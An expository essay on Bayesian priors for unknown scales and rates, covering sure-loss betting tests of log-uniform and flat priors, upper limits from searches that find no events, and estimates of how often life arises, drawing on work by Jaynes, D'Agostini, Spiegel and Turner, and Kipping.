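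The bookie fails the test if the gambler has a strategy whose expected gain is above some fixed positive amount for every possible true value. The gambler may still lose on a particular occasion, so the bookie's loss is sure only on average, over many rounds. De Finetti's original test was about guaranteed losses, and Eaton and Freedman note in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors* that some people consider the move to conditional bets and expected gains a small change and others a major one.

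Heath and Sudderth give an example in which a flat prior on a scale parameter fails. Suppose a meter's reading x is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times the true value θ. A flat prior on θ gives a posterior density proportional to 1/θ between 2x/3 and 2x, so after every reading the bookie announces a probability of ln(3/2)/ln 3, or about 37%, that θ is no larger than x. But θ is no larger than x half the time, whatever θ is. A gambler who pays 37 cents for a bet that pays $1 if θ is no larger than x therefore gains 13 cents on average. With the log-uniform prior, the price is 50 cents and the gambler gains nothing on average.

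The flat prior also produces worse estimates. If the aim is to minimize the error as a fraction of the estimate, the flat prior gives the estimate 4x/3, which has an average error of 28.4% for every θ. Heath and Sudderth show that 2x/√3 has a smaller average error for every θ. The log-uniform prior gives this estimate, which has an average error of 26.8%.

The same kind of bet rules out every other power of a single unknown scale. Suppose a positive reading x has density (1/σ)h(x/σ), and let u = x/σ. In repeated readings, u has density h(u) whatever σ is. A bookie who uses the prior σ^(−k) gives u a posterior density proportional to

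u^(k−1)h(u).

The two densities match only if k = 1. For any other k that gives a proper posterior, the bookie consistently prices bets on some range of u too low, and the gambler can keep taking them. Indifference to units allows every power of σ, so the case for 1/σ needs a further argument, which the sure-loss test supplies. The test doesn't show that 1/σ describes ignorance, since a bookie with any proper prior also avoids a sure loss.

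Heath and Sudderth prove that a bookie's odds pass the test exactly when they form the posterior of some finitely additive prior. When the mean and variance of a normal distribution are unknown, the usual posterior from the prior 1/σ passes. So odds set after seeing the data can be sensible even if the finitely additive prior behind them is a strange opinion. In *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (1989), they give conditions under which posteriors from other improper priors pass.

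The prior 1/σ² fails the sure-loss test because it is overconfident. In the thermometer example, it gave 71% for something that happens half the time. A bookie who uses it will pay 71 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the true temperature lies between two readings, and a gambler who sells such bets makes an average profit of 21 cents on each, whatever μ and σ are. So 1/σ² avoids the marginalization paradox for μ/σ but exposes its user to a sure loss. The prior that causes the paradox has no such loss. The sure loss seems more serious than the paradox, because it costs the bookie money at every true value.

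But a gambler can still find a small advantage against 1/σ. The slides describe a result that Buehler and Feddersen published in 1963. Suppose the gambler picks a reference temperature in advance, such as 20 °C, and bets only if the distance between it and the average of the two readings is at most three quarters of the gap between the readings. The 1/σ prior still gives a 50% probability that the true temperature lies between the readings. But it lies between them in more than 51.8% of such cases, whatever μ and σ are, and in about 80% if the true temperature is exactly 20 °C. The rule selects pairs with large gaps, which are more likely to have the true temperature between them.

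The bookie still passes Heath and Sudderth's test, because the chance to make this bet can be extremely rare. If the true temperature is far from 20 °C compared with the thermometer's error, the readings almost never meet the condition. The gambler's expected gain per round is always positive but can be as close to zero as we like, and the bookie fails the test only if that gain always stays above some fixed positive amount.

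### Several scales at once

Eaton and Freedman's main result is about several unknown scales that may be correlated. Suppose a workshop tests p instruments together n times, so that each test gives a list of p errors. The errors are normal with mean zero. Their sizes and correlations form an unknown covariance matrix Σ. The prior from Jeffreys's general rule is proportional to

|Σ|^(−(p+1)/2),

where |Σ| is the determinant. It does not change if someone replaces the p errors by any p independent combinations of them. Eaton and Freedman prove that anyone who uses this prior to predict the next list of errors is open to a sure loss if p is at least 2 and n is at least p. If p = 1, the prior is the log-uniform prior for a single σ, and their argument finds no fault with it.

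Suppose two thermometers are tested together twice, and let s be the square root of the sum of the squares of the first thermometer's two errors. Someone who analyses only that thermometer, using the log-uniform prior, gives a 71% probability that its next error will be smaller in size than s. This matches the frequency in repeated tests for any true σ. Someone who analyses both thermometers with the general rule gives a probability of 50%, whatever errors they have seen. A gambler can therefore pay this second person 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the next error is smaller than s, and gain 21 cents per bet on average, regardless of the two scales and their correlation.

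The difference comes from which transformations must leave the prior unchanged. For one scale, these are multiplications by a positive number, and a prior can be invariant under them without leading to a sure loss. For two or more variables, requiring invariance under every possible way of mixing the variables is a much stronger demand. According to Eaton and Freedman's review of earlier work, every set of predictions that meets it may be open to a sure loss. Avoiding this requires treating some combinations of the variables differently from others, for example by analysing the first thermometer on its own.

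## Rates of rare events: a search that finds nothing, and life arising once

For a single unknown scale, the log-uniform prior passes betting tests that other priors fail, provided that its posterior has a finite total. When the unknown is the rate of a rare event, that total is often infinite. Physicists have this problem when a search finds nothing, and astronomers have it when they ask how often life begins, because they know of only one case.

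### Two observers with different watches

Suppose a detector clicks at random at an unknown rate r. The probability of n clicks in time t is e^(−rt)(rt)ⁿ/n!, which is the Poisson distribution. Jaynes derives a prior for r by imagining two people who observe the same detector with watches that run at different speeds.

An interval that lasts t on one watch lasts t' on the other, with t = qt'. The expected number of clicks in the interval can't depend on the watch, so r't' = rt, and r' = qr. Since changing watches rescales the rate, the rest of the derivation is the same as for a ruler's typical error. If both observers are completely ignorant of the time scale, they must use the same prior f, so f(r) = q f(qr) for every q, and f is proportional to 1/r.

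If one watch counts minutes and the other counts hours, q is 60. The prior gives 1 to 10 clicks per minute the same weight as 1 to 10 clicks per hour.

### A search that finds nothing

An experiment looks for an event that may never happen, such as the decay of a proton, and finds none. If we take the length of the search as the unit of time, the rate r is the expected number of events during the search. The likelihood of finding none is e^(−r), and the formal posterior is proportional to e^(−r)/r.

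The prior has infinite weight at both very low and very high rates. The search removes the infinite weight at high rates, which would have produced events, but hardly changes the weight at low rates. The weight between 1 and 10 falls from 2.3 to 0.2, while the weight between 0.01 and 0.1 is still about 2.2. The total weight near zero remains infinite, so the posterior gives no probabilities.

An analyst can get probabilities by choosing a lowest possible rate and cutting the prior off there.

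| Prior | Probability that r exceeds 1 | 95% upper limit on r |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, r above 10⁻³ | 3.5% | 0.79 |
| Log-uniform, r above 10⁻⁶ | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Log-uniform, r above 10⁻¹² | 0.8% | 0.17 |
| Flat | 37% | 3.0 |

The search does not help in choosing between the first three rows, because an empty result is almost certain whether the rate is 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹². A carpenter could use experience to set an upper limit on a ruler's error, but nobody has experience of how rarely protons decay.

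The probability and the upper limit both approach zero as the cut-off does. D'Agostini objects that the 1/r prior therefore gives the same result, "0 ± 0", regardless of the experiment's size, sensitivity and running time.

### Events mixed with background

One observed event solves the problem if nothing else could have caused the event. The likelihood is then re^(−r), and multiplying it by the 1/r prior gives the posterior e^(−r), which integrates to one. The probability that r exceeds 1 is 37%, and cutting off the prior below r = 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹² barely changes it.

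Most detectors also record background events, which look like the events being sought but have other causes. In D'Agostini's example, researchers expect one background event per day and observe five. The chance of at least five from background alone is about 0.4%. The likelihood is proportional to e^(−r)(1 + r)⁵, which equals 1 when r is zero, because background could have produced all five events. The posterior therefore has infinite weight near zero again, and would however many events were observed.

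With cut-offs of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the probability that r exceeds 1 is 85%, 79% and 70%. The cut-off matters less than it did for the empty search, and its influence shrinks quickly as evidence accumulates. If the researchers had observed 20 events, a cut-off would need more than a million billion zeros after the decimal point to change the answer by one percentage point. The total would still be infinite, but this would not matter in practice.

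The problem is worse when the rate of false positives is also unknown. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) finds that a diffuse prior on that rate makes it implausible that a search for life on other planets could ever establish that life exists.

A log-uniform prior on the spread between groups fails for the same reason. Andrew Gelman showed this in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006), using data on coaching for a college admissions test in eight American schools. The estimated gains range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. The unknown spread is the standard deviation of the schools' true effects. Sampling error could have produced all the differences between schools, just as background could have produced all five events. The likelihood therefore stays well above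 zero as the spread approaches zero, so the posterior has an infinite total. The likelihood at a spread of 1 point is 99% of its value at zero, and at 5 points it is 80%. Gelman recommended a flat prior on the standard deviation when there are enough groups, as there are here.

### The flat prior and the monopole search

When a search finds no events, particle physicists often report the upper limit of 3 events that a flat prior gives. In a 1998 paper that D'Agostini quotes, the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins named 1/μ as a common non-informative prior for a positive quantity μ. They wrote that the flat prior "has no basis that we know of in Bayesian theory", and used this to argue for a non-Bayesian method. D'Agostini worries that uncritical recommendations of standard priors encourage such attacks, because practitioners come to think only officially approved priors are allowed.

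But he also shows that the flat prior can give an answer nobody believes. Magnetic monopoles are hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole. A researcher runs a cheap 1 m² detector for one day, finds no monopoles, and reports a 95% upper limit of 3 per m² per day. The researcher is therefore claiming a 5% probability that the true flux exceeds 1,095 per m² per year. They would never bet on that at 19 to 1, because they know detectors of around 1,000 m² have run for years without a convincing signal.

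If such a detector had run for ten years and found nothing, the flat prior would have given a limit of 0.0003 per m² per year. An extra day with a 1 m² detector would not change that limit. The monopole researcher's mistake is to ignore the earlier searches when analysing the day's data, and the 1/r prior would not correct it.

D'Agostini still recommends the flat prior to anyone who insists on a probability limit. He argues that people who plan and pay for a dedicated experiment must expect to see a reasonable number of events, and that any prior consistent with that expectation gives much the same limit. This is a fair description of a large proton-decay experiment, but not of the one-day monopole search.

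For searches at the edge of what a detector can see, he would rather publish no posterior at all. He proposes the likelihood ratio

R(r) = P(data | r) / P(data | r = 0),

which compares how well each rate explains the data with how well background alone explains them. For three possible results it takes these values:

| Rate r | No background, none seen | 1 expected, 1 seen | 1 expected, 5 seen |
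|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 7.3 |

If R is close to 1 at a given rate, the experiment was not sensitive enough to change beliefs about that rate, and if R is close to 0, the data rule the rate out for almost any prior. Results from independent experiments are combined by multiplying their values of R. D'Agostini would allow a conventional bound, such as the rate at which R falls to 0.05, as long as nobody calls it a 95% probability limit. For a search that finds nothing, that bound is 3 events, the same as the flat prior gives.

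Readers can start from their own prior opinions. Someone who thought there was one chance in 1,000 of a real signal of about 4 events per day, and otherwise expected no signal, would give that signal a probability of 5% after seeing five events. Someone who began with one chance in 100 would reach 37%. D'Agostini thinks that researchers who hesitate over such a result but feel they must publish it hold roughly these kinds of opinions.

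### Whether the event is possible

Jaynes had come across posteriors of this kind in 1968 and thought they were right. He considered trials with an unknown chance of success θ. To define complete ignorance, he imagined a population so confused by conflicting reports that new evidence would multiply everyone's odds on success by the same factor without changing the overall distribution of opinions. The resulting prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is log-uniform in the odds θ/(1 − θ).

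After n trials without a success, the posterior is proportional to θ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹, and its weight near zero is infinite. Jaynes explains that someone with this prior isn't sure that success and failure are both physically possible. Once they have seen one of each, they know both are possible, and their posterior is the uniform distribution that Laplace used as a prior.

Jaynes's example is a jar of an unknown chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist immediately infers that every sample will. After that one result, Laplace's uniform prior gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve, whereas Jaynes's prior leads to overwhelming weight on θ = 1.

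The same reply works for rates. A search that finds no proton decays has not shown that protons can decay, so we can't infer from it how often they do. One unmistakable decay would show that they can, and the posterior would then have a finite integral, but five events that might all be background would not show this.

This explains the infinite weight, but it doesn't make the posterior a good description of an open question. Without a cut-off, the posterior gives infinitely more weight to rates below one in a trillion than to all higher rates, even after a very short search. A person who suspects that the event is impossible can instead give r = 0 its own probability. Suppose they give it 50% and spread the other 50% over positive rates in proportion to e^(−r). An empty search lasting one unit of time then raises the probability that the event is impossible to 67%, and an empty search ten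 times as long raises it to 92%. These figures depend on the length of the search, as they should, but they also depend on the starting 50% and the shape of the rest, which are opinions.

The chemical example is appealing largely because chemists already know that samples of the same pure compound behave alike. Seeds are less uniform, so a gardener who sees one sprout does not conclude that all the others will.

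### The rate at which life begins

Astronomers face a similar problem in estimating λ, the rate per billion years (Gyr) at which life begins on a planet like the early Earth. They know of one event, which should be enough to give a finite posterior. But nobody would be asking the question on a planet where life had never begun, so it is doubtful whether that event is evidence about λ. Most analyses therefore take life on Earth as given and infer λ only from how early it appeared.

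In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life has more than a 13% chance of arising on a planet like Earth. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traces this result to their flat prior on q, the chance that life begins in a given 200-million-year interval. Under that prior, q was as likely to be between 0 and 0.02 as between 0.49 and 0.51. Their prior is proportional to 1/μ² in terms of the expected waiting time μ = 1/λ, which makes very long waits improbable before anyone looks at the data.

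Brewer instead uses the prior 1/μ for the waiting time μ. If the Earth has been suitable for life for 4.3 Gyr and life began 0.25 Gyr into that period, the likelihood is highest when μ is about 0.25 Gyr. It falls as μ increases beyond that, but never below about a sixth of its peak. This is because if life is extremely rare and nevertheless arose here, it was equally likely to begin at any time in the 4.3 Gyr, so an early start is only moderately unlikely. The posterior therefore has infinite weight at long waiting times, and Brewer concludes that no probability interval for μ exists without further information.

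Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, add that intelligent observers need time to evolve. They ask how probable it is that life appeared as early as it did, given that it appeared early enough for people to be here now. The likelihood is

(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂)),

where Δt₁ is the time life took to appear, at most, and Δt₂ is the time it could have taken and still left room for us. In their "optimistic" case, Δt₁ is 0.2 Gyr and Δt₂ is 3 Gyr. The likelihood is close to 1 for high rates and close to 0.2/3, or 1/15, for low ones, so the data can favour a high rate over a very low one by at most 15 to 1. Less favourable assumptions about the dates reduce this to 1.1 to 1. A hypothetical case in which life took only 10 million years raises it to 300 to 1, but they have no direct evidence that life began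 so quickly.

They try three forms of prior, all with a highest rate of 1,000 per Gyr. For the log-uniform prior they use three lowest rates, which correspond roughly to life arising once per 200 stars, once in the galaxy and once in the observable universe. The table uses their optimistic likelihood with these priors.

| Prior | Probability that λ is below 1 per Gyr, before the data | After the data |
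|---|---|---|
| Flat in the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Flat in the waiting time, up to 1,000 Gyr | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Log-uniform, λ above 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| Log-uniform, λ above 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| Log-uniform, λ above 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |

Spiegel and Turner give about 12% for the third row, but integrating their formula directly gives 9%. In every row, the data reduce the odds on a low rate by a factor of about 6 to 12. The differences between the rows come almost entirely from the priors. Spiegel and Turner consider the log-uniform prior the most appropriate because it represents "scale-invariant ignorance", but they admit that nobody knows the right bounds. A small enough lower bound would bring the probability of a low rate arbitrarily close to 1.

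Such bounds can later look like findings. *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* (2026) states that Bayesian analyses "support" a rate between 10⁻³ and 10³ per Gyr, but those are the two ends of the prior in the third row. The paper uses the range only for a rough estimate and describes its conclusion as robust to large errors in the rate. *From Little Red Dots to Living Worlds* (2026), which estimates how many planets could have been supplied with molecules from the early universe, is more careful. It states that nobody has measured the probability of life beginning, that the posterior depends on the prior, and that the data give no lower bound.

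A second, independent origin of life in the solar system would change this, because our existence does not depend on it. Spiegel and Turner consider the case where life arose on Mars within half a billion years of the planet becoming suitable. The likelihood gains a factor of 1 − e^(−0.5λ), which is proportional to λ when λ is small and so cancels the 1/λ in the prior. The probability that λ is below 1 per Gyr then falls to about 1% for all three lower bounds.

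### An "objective" estimate

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, calls the log-uniform prior "simply unacceptable as an objective prior for this problem", because nobody can choose its lower bound objectively. He imagines rerunning the Earth's history many times and lets f be the fraction of reruns in which life begins within the T = 5.3 Gyr for which the planet can support intelligent beings. If life begins at a constant rate λ, then f = 1 − e^(−λT), and Jeffreys's general rule gives f a prior proportional to f^(−1/2)(1 − f)^(−1/2). This prior has a finite total and assigns equal probability to f being above or below one half.

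Kipping's prior needs no lower bound, but it strongly disfavors very low rates. It gives a probability of about 5 in a million that λ is below 10⁻¹¹ per Gyr, or roughly one origin of life in the galaxy. Spiegel and Turner's widest log-uniform prior gives 44%. Kipping's prior also depends on T, which he estimates from the gradual brightening of the Sun. As with the hollow cube, the scale comes from a known quantity rather than from ignorance, and it is hard to see why the Sun's future should affect beliefs about prebiotic chemistry.

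Kipping's main results don't use this prior. For them, he compares only two extreme hypotheses, that life begins very fast and that it begins very slowly, and he also treats the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown. Let a be the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the earliest evidence of life. If intelligence is slow to evolve, the comparison works as follows.

1. If life is slow too, every pair of waiting times that fits within T is equally probable. On a graph with one waiting time on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2.
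2. Life began at some unknown point before its earliest trace. The pairs that agree with the record therefore fill a square of area a², and their probability is 2a²/T².
3. If life is fast, it begins almost at once, and only the wait for intelligence is uncertain. The probability of agreement with the record is then a/T.
4. The ratio of the two is T/(2a).

This formula holds when the whole square lies inside the triangle, and Kipping gives a longer one for later dates. If intelligence evolves faster than assumed, the ratio is higher, so he presents it as a minimum. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) updates the ratio with a new date that other researchers had estimated, from duplicated genes, for the last common ancestor of all living things.

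| Earliest evidence of life | Age | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.465 Gyr | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 3.7 Gyr | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal (disputed) | 4.1 Gyr | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 Gyr | 13 to 1 |

The last figure is above 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence. Uncertainty about the ancestor's date gives the odds a 68% range of 9.9 to 18.4. For the central date, the odds stay at 10 to 1 or more whatever lifespan Kipping assumes for the biosphere, and even if an unknown civilization had existed 535 million years ago. He warns that the date is a recent estimate that may not survive scrutiny, and that conditions like the early Earth's may be rare. His 2020 analysis also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

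Given the model, the figure of 13 does come from the data, but it is close to the 15 that Spiegel and Turner had found in their optimistic case and called borderline. They and Kipping disagree less about the evidence than about what to do with it. Kipping (2020) points out that such a ratio equals the odds between two hypotheses only for someone who considers them equally likely beforehand. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against a fast start would still be at nearly 8 to 1 against it. Because he compares two extremes, Kipping doesn't need a prior spread over twenty or more powers of ten, but he still needs one that divides belief between the two hypotheses.

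### Whether our own existence counts

All these estimates treat the existence of life on Earth as uninformative. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, thinks this is a mistake. Scientists often test a theory against known facts by asking how probable the theory made them beforehand, as Einstein did with the shift in Mercury's orbit. Whitmire therefore asks how probable life on Earth was before it began.

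He compares the typical wait for life with the time a planet stays habitable. The wait depends on chemistry and the habitable period depends on the Sun, so he expects them to differ by a large factor. If the wait is much shorter, life was almost certain to arise on Earth. If it is much longer, he puts that probability below 1/10. The fact that life did arise therefore favours a short wait by more than 10 to 1, and with equal priors the probability of a short wait is above 91%.

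Both numbers depend on what Whitmire means by "much longer". If he had meant a factor of 100 instead of 10, he would have got more than 100 to 1 and 99%. His argument still affects the log-uniform prior. If life on Earth counts as an ordinary event, the likelihood gains a factor proportional to λ at low rates, and the posterior becomes finite there, as it did for a detector without background. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts Whitmire's reasoning but adds that an inference from a single case has limited significance.

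In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show how strong a conclusion such reasoning can support. Suppose Alice knows nothing about the universe except that she exists, and puts a log-uniform prior on the chance that life arises at a suitable site. If she updates on the fact that someone exactly like her exists, she becomes 99.9% sure that this chance exceeds one in 1,000, and so would conclude that the galaxy is full of life without looking outside her room.

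They avoid this by also counting the probability that Alice is the observer doing the reasoning, which is lower if there are many others. Suppose there are N habitable planets, each of which stays habitable for a time T, and life on Alice's planet began at time t. The likelihood is then proportional to

(1 − e^(−NλT)) × λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT)).

The first factor is the probability that life arises anywhere. The second is a simplified form of Kipping's likelihood, and a small adjustment turns it into the one Brewer used in 2008. Brewer and colleagues conclude that early life on Earth does not rule out pessimistic values of λ.

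The first factor also gives the 1/λ prior a finite posterior without an artificial cut-off, because it falls towards zero once λ is below about 1/(NT), where probably no planet would have life. This fits Jaynes's view, since the existence of an observer shows that life is possible. But the posterior then depends on N. With T = 10 Gyr and t = 0.5 Gyr, the posterior probability that λ is below 10⁻³ per Gyr is 29% if there are a million habitable planets and 66% if there are 10²². If there were infinitely many, the first factor would equal 1 for every positive λ, and the total weight would again be infinite.
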